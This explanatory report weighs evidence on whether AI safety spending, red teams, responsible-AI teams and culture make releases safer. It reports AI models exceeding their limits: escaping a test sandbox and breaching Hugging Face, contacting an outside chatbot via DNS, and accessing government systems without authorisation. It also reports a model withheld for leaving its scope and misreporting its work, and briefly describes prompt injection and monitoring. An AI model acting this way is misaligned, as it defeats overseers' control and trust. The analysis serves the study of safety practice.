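# Do safety budgets, red teams and internal culture make AI releases safer? The evidence

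## How an AI release is decided and how its safety can be measured

An AI release happens when a company lets people outside it use a new model or a product built on one. A few frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose models. Far more companies build finished models into their own products and services, such as a bank's help desk or a tool for sorting job applications.

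Frontier developers and ordinary companies both employ people to make their AI systems safer. A responsible-AI team finds and reduces harms from a company's AI products, such as bias, loss of privacy or unsafe output. A safety team at an AI developer works on dangerous capabilities, model misbehaviour and safeguards, which are measures that limit harmful use or behaviour (trained refusals, filters, access limits, monitoring). Developers also bring in external red teams, people from outside the company who try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its makers can fix the faults.

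Safety culture is the set of shared habits and expectations that determine how safety is weighed against other goals in daily work. Researchers usually study it with questionnaires, which measure safety climate, or employees' perception of how much their organisation values safety. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that members can admit errors or raise concerns without being punished. Whistleblowing is the reporting of suspected wrongdoing or danger through a formal channel inside or outside the organisation.

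Safety work makes a release safer only if money pays for people and computing time, those people find real faults, the findings reach somebody with the power to act on them, and that person changes the product. If any of these steps fails, a company can spend heavily and still ship the same system.

### The steps of a release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment (employees use the model for practical work) and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a review before internal deployment. These early reviews matter because a model can do damage before any customer has used it. In the summer of 2026 two OpenAI models under test broke out of their isolated environment and breached Hugging Face, another AI company.

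Researchers first train a model on a large amount of data and then refine it, partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI now runs this reinforcement learning for its frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes (closed computing environments) that it tests by having teams of its own strongest models attack them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The proposal is based on the safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power already use, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

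The safety budget at this first step is mostly computing power and time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. A spokesperson said that customers would not pay for it directly, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, and used the time to harden its research environments and widen its monitoring, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

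Next, the developer's staff measure what the model can do. The roles and terms below come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company started to rewrite in August 2026. Staff decide in advance which scores would signal danger, and they run automated tests on every model the framework covers. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can accept the results or ask for a "deep dive", which may mean expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or evaluation by outsiders.

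OpenAI classes a model as High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it opens a new kind of route to such harm. OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well.

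OpenAI treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound because people keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. A team with more time and computing power will usually get closer to the true figure, but pressure to release a model reduces the time for testing. In 2025, reports appeared that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then its chief of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

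Outsiders may test the model too. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides their work into independent evaluations, reviews of OpenAI's own methods, and tests in which subject specialists try realistic tasks with the model and score its help. Red-teaming is separate work in which testers attack particular safeguards. Before GPT-4o launched, more than 100 external red teamers from 29 countries tested successive versions of the model over several months, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. The developer controls much of what outside testers can achieve, because it chooses when to involve them and which version they see, and it pays most of them. OpenAI does not tie payment to results, but it reviews and approves what assessors publish.

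A more recent arrangement is the embedded assessor, an independent evaluator with continuing access to a developer's internal systems, documents or staff. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's first such agreements, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

If the tests show danger, the safety team adds safeguards and must argue that they are enough. Against malicious users, OpenAI's staff can argue that nobody can get the dangerous capability out of the model, that monitors will catch abusers before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale, or that the people with access will not misuse it. For each safeguard, they are supposed to specify how to measure its effect and what level it must reach. The number of investigators supporting the monitors depends on the budget, while the company's norms determine how high the required level is and whether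 anyone quietly lowers it when a launch date approaches.

The next step is the release gate, where a named person or committee may approve, restrict, delay or cancel a release. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision, and the board may reverse it. The leadership that makes the final decision also appoints the group's members, provides the resources for safeguards and may decide without the group's participation, so the influence of a recommendation depends a good deal on custom. Competition can also shift the standard. OpenAI reserves the right, under stated conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without them. Anthropic writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*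 (2026) that it cannot commit unilaterally to its own industry-wide recommendations, and it weighs the risks of its models against their benefits to the world.

At launch, a frontier developer typically publishes a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The developer may release the model to everyone at once or to gradually larger groups of users. It then begins post-deployment monitoring, which means watching the released system for misuse and failure and acting on what it finds. OpenAI (2025) assigns this work to its platform safety teams, who write the usage policies, monitor how people use the models, take action against violators and share what they learn with the teams that work on earlier stages.

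A company that buys an AI model from a developer joins the release process after the model has been trained. It cannot retrain the model, but it chooses which model to use, what data and tools to connect to it, which customers get it first and who reads the complaints. Its responsible-AI team therefore has its best chance to influence these choices while colleagues are still designing the product.

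### Four release outcomes

Budgets, headcounts and hours of testing are inputs, while a release outcome is what happened to the release and its safety. Four outcomes can be observed, at least in principle.

The plainest measure is a changed decision, where someone restricted, delayed or cancelled a release they would otherwise have let go ahead. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation and on how it reported its work to users (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

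It is hard to know what a company would otherwise have done. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a poor product, so OpenAI might have held this one back even with a much smaller safety team. Jain described a trade-off between staying in scope and avoiding laziness, and said that the model was better than earlier ones on laziness. A hold can also turn out to be a delay. KBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of new model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic at first declined to release its Mythos model to the public because it was too good at finding dormant software bugs, then released a version several months later. A useful record of a changed decision therefore includes the original plan, the reason for departing from it and what the company finally did. If a safety review never stops a release, the products may all have been safe or the reviewers may have had no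 power.

Safeguard strength is easier to quantify, by running the same test before and after a change. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test in which automated attackers tried to extract a model's hidden reasoning, which a rival could use to train a copy without the safeguards. The average attack succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because the model changed along with the safeguards, these figures cannot show how much each contributed to the drop. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to test the old model with the new safeguards and the new model with the old ones.

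A success rate also means little without a measure of the attacker's effort. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. At *p* = 0.002, an attacker has an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 350 attempts, which is easy for a program but tedious for a person. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn and defenders may ban them along the way. Because effort matters, OpenAI lists "success per resources" among the measures it could use for red-teaming.

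Attack success rates from different years are comparable only if the attackers also stay the same. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it had met its goal of building an internal method at least as good at finding ways past its biological-weapons filters as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. If the company tests next year's filters with a stronger method than it used on last year's, the success rate may rise even though the filters have improved.

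Harm per unit of use is the outcome that matters most to the public. It is the number of harmful failures divided by the number of conversations, users or completed tasks. If a product causes 50 harmful failures in 10 million conversations and a year later 90 in 30 million, the count has risen by 80% but the rate has fallen from 5 per million to 3. A count alone can therefore make a product look more dangerous just because it is used more. But the rate treats a rude answer and a dangerous one alike unless somebody grades the failures by severity. It is also nearly useless for catastrophes. Thousands of deaths from one system would be so rare that a clean record over a few years is weak evidence about the odds, so capability tests and safeguard tests have to be used instead.

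Finally, safety can be measured by the time it takes to detect and fix a fault. This includes at least two intervals, from the start of the failure to its discovery and from discovery to a lasting repair, and companies tend to publish the more flattering one. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, which lets OpenAI halt a research job within 35 seconds of deciding to intervene. That figure excludes detection time, so if a monitor took two days to detect the problem, the total would be just over two days.

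The September 2026 incident shows the same gap. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, a model in training reached an outside chatbot through DNS requests, the look-ups that turn website names into network addresses, and OpenAI says its monitor caught this. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Those 11 days are the length of the halt, whereas a detection time would run from the model's first outside request to the alarm. Public disclosure can add a long delay. OpenAI models accessed Australian government websites and systems without authorisation in June 2026, and the public learned of it in late September.

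### Why cause is hard to show

Suppose all four outcomes were on record for every company. It would still be hard to tell whether safety budgets had improved them.

One reason is confounding, which occurs when a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the effect. Here that factor is danger, because riskier products get more safety staff. Suppose a company assigns two reviewers to a spelling aid and twenty to a medical adviser. The spelling aid fails harmfully 5 times a year. The medical adviser fails 30 times, but would fail 60 times without its reviewers. Those reviewers have halved the harm, yet a naive comparison would suggest that reviewers increase it, because the product with ten times the staff has six times the failures. OpenAI's rules create the same pattern by requiring stronger safeguards for more dangerous models. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra could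 find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This made it the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and triggered mandatory stronger safeguards, so OpenAI's most dangerous model in that field was also its most heavily guarded.

Reverse causation can also mislead, because incidents can lead companies to spend more on safety. OpenAI extended its monitoring and rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face breach, so its safety effort and its incidents would appear to rise together in 2026. Checking which came first only partly solves the problem, because managers also act on what they expect. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards.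 Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. If incidents still occurred in 2027, the spending would have come before them without causing them.

Companies also change many things at once. Since July 2026, OpenAI has changed its sandboxes, monitoring, review documents and alignment requirements (the standards for whether a model does what its developers intend). If incidents fell next year, nobody could tell how much each change had contributed.

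A developer that decides which tests to publish can show its successes and leave out the rest, and outside assessors only partly correct for this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms of one assessor, Apollo Research. Under these terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

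Random assignment would solve most of these problems, but no company sets its safety budget at random. There are also too few frontier developers for statistical adjustment to help much. A trial within one company is more realistic. A firm with forty product features awaiting launch could pick twenty at random for two extra weeks of red-teaming and compare the results with the other twenty. Such work is scarce. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, of which only two used controlled experiments.

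### Detection bias, with an example

Incident counts are subject to detection bias, because organisations that look harder for problems record more of them. Two companies whose systems are equally safe and get the same amount of use could therefore record different numbers of incidents.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful failures | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 70% |
| Failures recorded | 20 | 42 |
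| Failures missed | 80 | 18 |

Company B is safer than Company A because it has 40% fewer failures and fewer than a quarter as many go undetected. But B ranks worse by recorded incidents, with 42 against A's 20. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the detection rate, and B's detection rate is 3.5 times A's. B would look better than A only if its detection rate fell below one third. An executive whose bonus depended on the recorded count would have a reason to let that happen.

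The same arithmetic makes comparisons over time misleading. Suppose that A hires a monitoring team, raises its detection rate to 50% and cuts its true failures from 100 to 70. Its recorded incidents would rise from 20 to 35, a 75% increase, even though its true failures fell by 30%. Researchers who study error reporting in hospitals know this problem well.

AI companies are now in this position. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, report that OpenAI disclosed the incidents as it rolled out a new process for reporting safety issues internally. If the process works, OpenAI's incident count should rise for a while even if its models behave no worse. California alleges in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a "loss of control" and a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety. Whatever the court decides, 80 is a raw count,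 so it cannot be used to rank OpenAI against a company that searches its logs less thoroughly. OpenAI has since announced its agreements with the four outside evaluators, which it presents as deepening its years of work with third parties.

A company can estimate its detection rate by planting known failures and counting how many its monitors catch. If they catch 35 of 50, the rate is about 70%, and 42 recorded incidents imply about 60 real ones. OpenAI's framework includes a similar proposal to have red teams test how much each monitor misses. Another method, which ecologists use to count animals, needs no planted cases. If an internal monitor finds 42 failures, an outside assessor finds 30, and 21 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 42 × 30 ÷ 21, or 60. This works only if the two searches are independent. If both miss the same well-hidden failures, which seems likely with a model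 that conceals its conduct, the estimate is too low.

### Grades of evidence

The strongest evidence that a safety measure changed a release comes from comparing groups of products, models or users that differ only in the measure, ideally because it was assigned at random. Individual safeguards are well suited to such tests. For example, OpenAI has given outside testers in biology and cybersecurity versions of a model with and without its safety mitigations. Comparing the two isolates the mitigations' effect, but it does not show whether a bigger safety team would have built better ones.

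A before-and-after change ranks next. The fall from 54.0% to 0.2% is an example, and anything else that changed in the meantime could explain it instead of the safeguards. Associations across companies rank lower, for example a finding that firms with larger responsible-AI teams report fewer complaints. They are fully exposed to confounding, reverse causation and detection bias, which can even reverse the direction of the association.

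A documented case traces one fault through records, from the finding to the decision and the altered product. It proves that safety work can have an effect but not how often it does, and companies have more reason to publicise the cases in which the system worked. The weakest grade of evidence is testimony, which is what employees, former employees and executives say happened. All of them have interests, but their testimony is sometimes the only evidence of what went on in a meeting. The evidence about the GPT-6.1 Astra decision is of both kinds. OpenAI's withholding of the model is documented, but the evidence for its reason is a statement by its head of safety systems.

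The order is a default, and a case study with dated internal records can deserve more trust than a correlation across six firms. The grade also describes only a study's design, not who did the measuring. A company's test of its own safeguards carries less weight than the same test run by an outsider who was free to publish a bad result.

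## How much companies spend on responsible AI and safety

A safety budget pays for staff, computing power, outside testers, monitoring and security. The staff include researchers who study how models misbehave, engineers who build filters and investigators who follow up alerts. Researchers need computing power because measuring a model's dangerous abilities means running it many times, and monitoring the model after release takes more. Security spending protects the model from theft and keeps it inside its sandbox during training.

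Accountants sort a company's costs by business function, and safety work falls under several functions. Anthropic's three main costs are running its Claude models for paying customers, research and development, and sales and marketing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. An experiment on model misbehaviour would presumably count as research and development, and a filter on customers' requests as a cost of serving them. The same work by a security engineer may protect the public from a stolen model and the company from a rival, so any division of the engineer's salary between safety and other costs would be arbitrary.

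Hardware spending is no easier to divide between safety and other work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool", planned "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". A company can use the same chip to answer customers' questions one hour and test a safeguard the next. Unless someone labels the jobs, nobody can work out later how much of the bill was for safety.

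### What developers have disclosed

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to give its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team worked on how to keep human control of AI systems far more capable than people. In May 2024, as the team was breaking up, Fortune cited unnamed sources who said it had never received that share. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Both accounts are testimony, and measuring the shortfall would require usage records.

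The pledge would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's compute even if the company had kept it, because it covered only 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. A developer's compute can grow very fast. Anthropic's compute bill, for example, rose from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026. 20% of the earlier bill would be $466 million, or about 5% of the later one. Pledging 20% of all future compute would have cost OpenAI far more.

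Anthropic has since published a measurement showing that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). Safety work includes alignment, evaluations and interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model. In research led by AI agents, the share was 12%.

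The company calls these figures conservative. When compute advanced safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work, according to Soni in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But Gan points out that the figures rest on best-effort labels for a single week. That is a short sample because AI training is uneven, so a large training run that week would lower the safety share even if the safety team had all the compute it wanted.

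The 6% is also a share of research compute only, so it probably leaves out the monitors that check customers' traffic. Monitoring can take a lot of compute, as the reported overhead of about 20% for OpenAI's new system suggests. Some safety research also depends more on people than on chips, so Anthropic acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

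Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it will let embedded assessors monitor metrics like these. That would help, because an outsider could see how staff had labelled each job. Anthropic also wants other developers to publish similar figures, though the industry has no standard method for producing them.

Staff numbers are another way to gauge effort. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Its revenue over the 12 months to September was roughly $35 billion, or $6.6 million per employee, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. These figures imply a workforce of a little over 5,000, so about 3% of staff moved. Only part of this work counts as safety spending, because reliability work also includes keeping a product online, whether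 or not it is safe.

### What Anthropic's prospectus leaves out

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares, on 26 October. In an earlier draft seen by Reuters, Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research and told investors that the returns on it were unclear, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also wrote that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

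The published version has far more financial detail, including hundreds of billions of dollars in chip and data-centre contracts and what Anthropic has promised to pay Amazon over ten years. But the figures that Tom's Hardware, Mint and Gan take from it include no safety budget or count of safety staff, so an investor would struggle to work out whether Anthropic's safety research had grown or shrunk since last year.

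Anthropic does tell investors that it has delayed releases and limited the initial availability of some models so that safety measures could keep pace. It also delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A delay can cost a great deal in lost sales, but those losses aren't recorded as a cost, so a company that holds a model back for two months may appear to spend no more on safety than one that releases on time.

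Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety in order to sound like a normal business. This is a commentator's reading, but the incentive is plausible. A company has reason to make its safety spending look small when selling shares and large when addressing regulators. Outsiders cannot check either version without a separate account of that spending.

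The totals at least give a sense of scale. Tom's Hardware took Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026, $8.95 billion, and subtracted $2.38 billion for serving paying customers and at most $640 million for free use of Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use. The table applies three possible safety shares to this sum, so its figures are illustrations rather than disclosed safety budgets.

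| Safety share of $5.93 billion | Amount over six months | Amount as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, as in Anthropic's July sample | $0.36 billion | 2% |
| 20%, as in OpenAI's pledge | $1.19 billion | 7% |
| One third | $1.98 billion | 12% |

The 6% row needs the most caution because it extrapolates from one week in July to the previous six months. It also assumes Anthropic's research compute and the Tom's Hardware estimate cover the same activities, which they may not.

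Raising the safety share from 6% to a third would have cost about $1.6 billion more in half a year. Buying that extra compute on top of everything else would have more than tripled Anthropic's operating loss for those months, which was $693 million. Anthropic might not have been able to buy it, though, since it tells investors that its customers consistently want more compute than it has. A larger safety share would therefore have come mostly out of the compute for capability research or serving customers.

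### Budgets at ordinary companies

A company that builds on someone else's model has no model-training bill of this kind. Its responsible-AI budget pays for reviewers, tests, staff training and software that tracks how the product behaves. Aisha Naseer, a research director at Huawei Technologies, said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is Your Organization Investing Enough in Responsible AI?* that the amounts "range from trivial to huge funds".

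That article reports on a 2023 survey of 1,240 people at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue. The survey asked how prepared their organisation was to give up revenue or accept higher costs for responsible AI. Fewer than half thought it was prepared to invest adequately. The Review and its partner, Boston Consulting Group, also asked a panel of 13 experts whether companies were investing enough, and 11 were reluctant to agree that they were.

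These results are old for a fast-moving field, and they measure opinion rather than money. Because opinions may depend on how much respondents know about AI risks, a large budget may get a worse rating than a small one. The panellists also had no agreed standard to apply. David Hardoon, then head of a data company in the Philippines, asked how anyone could call investment adequate before agreeing on how much was enough.

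Dollar figures alone wouldn't show which companies do more, because companies can count different things as responsible-AI spending. Suppose two banks each spend $2 million a year on ten people who review AI products. One reports that sum as its responsible-AI budget. The other adds its privacy lawyers and half of its security staff, and reports $6 million. A survey would show the second bank spending three times as much, although both do the same amount of AI review.

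The Review also warns that companies which invest very little may find no problems because they are not looking. This detection bias could reinforce itself if a small team finds few faults and executives conclude that there are few to find, so they keep the next budget small.

Even a generous budget can fail if the wrong part of the company holds it. The Review asks whether each large AI project should have its own responsible AI budget or the company should fund the work centrally. Project funding can bring reviewers in at the design stage, but it may leave them dependent on the manager whose launch they are supposed to question. Central funding makes them more independent of that manager but easier to leave out of early meetings.

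### Should developers give safety a fixed share?

Some researchers have proposed minimum levels of safety spending. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan recounts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research and for customers. The White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 contains no such minimum.

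The case for giving safety a fixed share is that safety research competes with new models inside the company. New models bring in revenue, and Anthropic told investors in its draft prospectus that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to keep up with rivals. The benefits of safety research are harder to see. If managers choose between the two every quarter, they may keep favoring new models for reasons that seem sensible at the time. A fixed share removes that choice, and unlike OpenAI's pledge, it can grow with the company.

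Gan, an economist, has modelled what more safety compute might achieve. In his model, a developer initially uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. Stronger AI models raise the risk of a catastrophe, while safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later risk, so it helps more when done early. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer continues at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety, especially early on, reduces this to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months the model covers.

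The percentages depend on risk levels that Gan assumed rather than measured, so they cannot show how much safety a real company would get for its spending. The model is more useful for comparing how much different safety commitments would slow capability research. In his starting proportions, safety and capability research together use 55 units. Under the one-third rule, safety would get 18.3 of these, and capability research would fall from 50 to 36.7. Gan assumes that the speed of research varies with the square root of its compute, so capability research would run at √(36.7 ÷ 50), or about 86%, of its former speed at any given level of capability and date. Because total compute keeps growing, progress that would have taken 18 months would take just under 20.

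A two-month delay is modest if the safety work is effective, but a developer that fears its rivals may still refuse to accept it alone. Gan also finds that taking extra safety compute from capability research costs less than taking it from customers when capability research makes up a large enough share of total compute. By his reading, Anthropic meets this condition, since its accounts put at least 73% of its compute spending into uses other than serving paying customers. This favours a rule based on research budgets over one that takes more compute from customers.

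The rule would be much harder to enforce than to calculate, because a developer could meet its quota by relabelling work. Suppose a company spends 6% of its research compute purely on safety and another 15% on projects that serve safety and capability equally. Under Anthropic's counting rule, its safety share is 6%. If it counted the joint projects as safety, its share would rise to 21%, and it could announce that it had passed OpenAI's old target without reallocating any compute.

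Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to limit this. Developers would log and classify every computing job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Any work that improved capabilities at all would count as capability work. Developers would also publish descriptions of a random sample of their other projects so that outsiders could judge whether the labels were fair.

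Dean and Larsen do not think their basic version could withstand determined cheating. Staff might misclassify work or move it to computers outside the audit, even without intending to deceive. With stronger auditing, they argue, the error could stay at about 6%. That may be enough to verify a large shift of compute away from capability research. But if it means 6% of all compute, the error is as large as the entire safety share that Anthropic reported for its research, so a small increase in that share would fall within the margin of error.

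Work that advances both safety and capability complicates safety budgets even when everyone labels it honestly. A method that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully, for example, can reduce dangerous behaviour and improve the product. Gan tests how much worse a fixed rule can perform than the best rule chosen with full knowledge. Under one of his budgets, the gap is at most 5.9 percentage points of catastrophe risk. Knowing beforehand whether safety work also advances capability would eliminate this gap, but knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

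Under the strict counting rule, joint projects never count towards the quota, so a developer trying to reach a third has a reason to drop them in favour of work with no commercial use, even when the joint projects would prevent more harm. A looser rule would protect those projects but bring back the incentive to relabel. An auditor would probably have to judge the larger joint projects individually, which requires technical knowledge and access to confidential research.

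Spending is also a poor measure of results. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, as Anthropic noted when it published its figures, so a low share does not prove neglect. The share can also rise when safety researchers receive nothing extra, as it will if Anthropic's postponed training run leaves capability research with less compute for a while.

Raising the share from 6% to a third would multiply safety compute by more than five if total research compute stayed the same. The number of people who know how to use it well would not grow nearly as fast, and a team required to use its whole allocation could end up running experiments of little value. A fixed share is therefore more convincing as a minimum that stops managers from taking the safety team's compute than as a target for how much the team should use.

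## What responsible-AI teams change in products

A single complaint can lead a responsible-AI team to change a product. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications, and a customer complains that people returning from parental leave almost never reach the shortlist.

Whoever reads the complaint has to recognise it as more than a support request and pass it to the responsible-AI team. The team then writes an impact assessment, which describes what the system does, whom it could hurt, how badly, and who must deal with the risk. Next, the team tests the software on pairs of applications that are identical except that one includes a one-year career break. The software shortlists 30% of the applications without a break and 18% of those with one, so a break cuts an applicant's chances by 40%.

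The team tells the product group to fix this. Engineers delete the field that records career breaks, but a second test still gives 20% against 30%, because the software can infer breaks from job dates. Deng and colleagues describe practitioners who made a similar mistake when they tried to remove bias by ignoring applicants' sex. The engineers then replace the dates with total years of experience, and the test gives 27% against 30%.

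Engineers may retrain the software between the test and the launch, so the team still has to repeat the test on the version that customers will receive. Otherwise the company could record the fault as fixed while the released version still had it.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 such reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, or about ten every working day. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", the company's term for uses that need closer vetting. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes an internal tool that gathers the requirements for each product in one place, which should make it easier to check whether a product group has met them.

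The effect of these reviews depends on how many led to a change and how many of those changes were still in place at launch. Microsoft says in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission that impact assessments and red-teaming inform its choice of safeguards and whether it deploys a system. It has also claimed that it declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

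Microsoft has published a case about Browse with Copilot, a feature that lets an AI model carry out tasks on websites. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, and the model may follow them as if they came from the user. Microsoft reports that the team mapped this risk and the risks to privacy, tried realistic attacks, added several layers of protection and launched the feature as a preview with user controls. Microsoft chose which cases to publish, so we can't infer from this one how often reviews change products.

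According to Thomson Reuters, *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, found that 72% of companies conducted no AI impact assessments.

### Central teams and staff in product groups

Companies can put their reviewers in one central team or place them in the groups that build each product. A central team, like central funding, makes reviewers more independent of product managers, and it can spot the same fault in several products. Its main weakness is that it is small for the number of products it has to cover. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and said that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. However, outside academics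 had repeatedly criticised his part of the business for racial bias in its algorithms.

Product groups also tend to consult a central team late, often after they have trained the model. By then a fix may need new data or labels, and the product manager controls the time and money for both. Early reviews went better because the product group could still change direction easily. Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely met open hostility. Their coworkers liked the idea of responsible AI but had launch dates to meet, which senior leaders set partly to beat investors' expectations.

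Staff inside a product group can raise a problem earlier, but their manager may judge them by the product's growth, which a successful warning can reduce. An intern at a company that earned its money from user engagement had to look for proof that restricting the platform would cost less than the harm it prevented. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there, and without it the company kept pursuing engagement.

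Reorganisations can undo the work of either kind of team. Reviewers without formal authority depend on personal relationships, which they lose when colleagues move. The same intern had three bosses in three months and struggled to find out which projects others had already tried.

Reviewers generally believe product managers have the final say, but product managers may disagree. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers and surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI for *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*. The managers saw themselves as upholding standards set by senior leaders, with little independent power to decide ethical questions. They could review their own team's work or protect private data without much support, but audits and launch delays required incentives from the organisation. If reviewers wait for product managers and product managers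 wait for executives, nobody may feel entitled to stop a launch, even when they all know about a problem.

Smith and colleagues found that leadership commitment and organisational principles made some responsible practices up to 14 times more likely. They used logistic regression, which usually gives odds ratios. If the 14 is an odds ratio and 20% of managers without that support follow a practice, about 78% of managers with it would, roughly four times as many. The answers are self-reported, and managers who already care about ethics may be more likely to notice their leaders' commitment.

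Clear ownership may help too. In McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), a survey of about 500 organisations, those with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on the survey's four-level maturity scale, while those where nobody was clearly accountable averaged 1.8. The scale rates a company's practices, including its governance, so clear ownership probably raises the score whether or not it makes products safer.

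The interviews suggest combining staff in product groups, who can find problems early, with a central team that sets the tests and can take disputes to senior leaders. Both would need authority to work. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a workshop whose participants wanted people at several levels of a company to be able to veto a system.

### What the research measures

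Most of what researchers know about these teams comes from asking people who work in or near them. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 106 used interviews (with an average of 27 participants), 28 used surveys, 26 used workshops, 3 observed people at work and 2 ran controlled experiments. Some used more than one method.

More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than building and launching AI. Practitioners described having too few staff and too little time, especially at start-ups. This agreement is hard to dismiss because it covers many companies and several years. But the studies mostly drew on similar people's accounts of similar obstacles, and employees in many departments would probably say they need more support. The count also doesn't measure how much harm the low priority caused.

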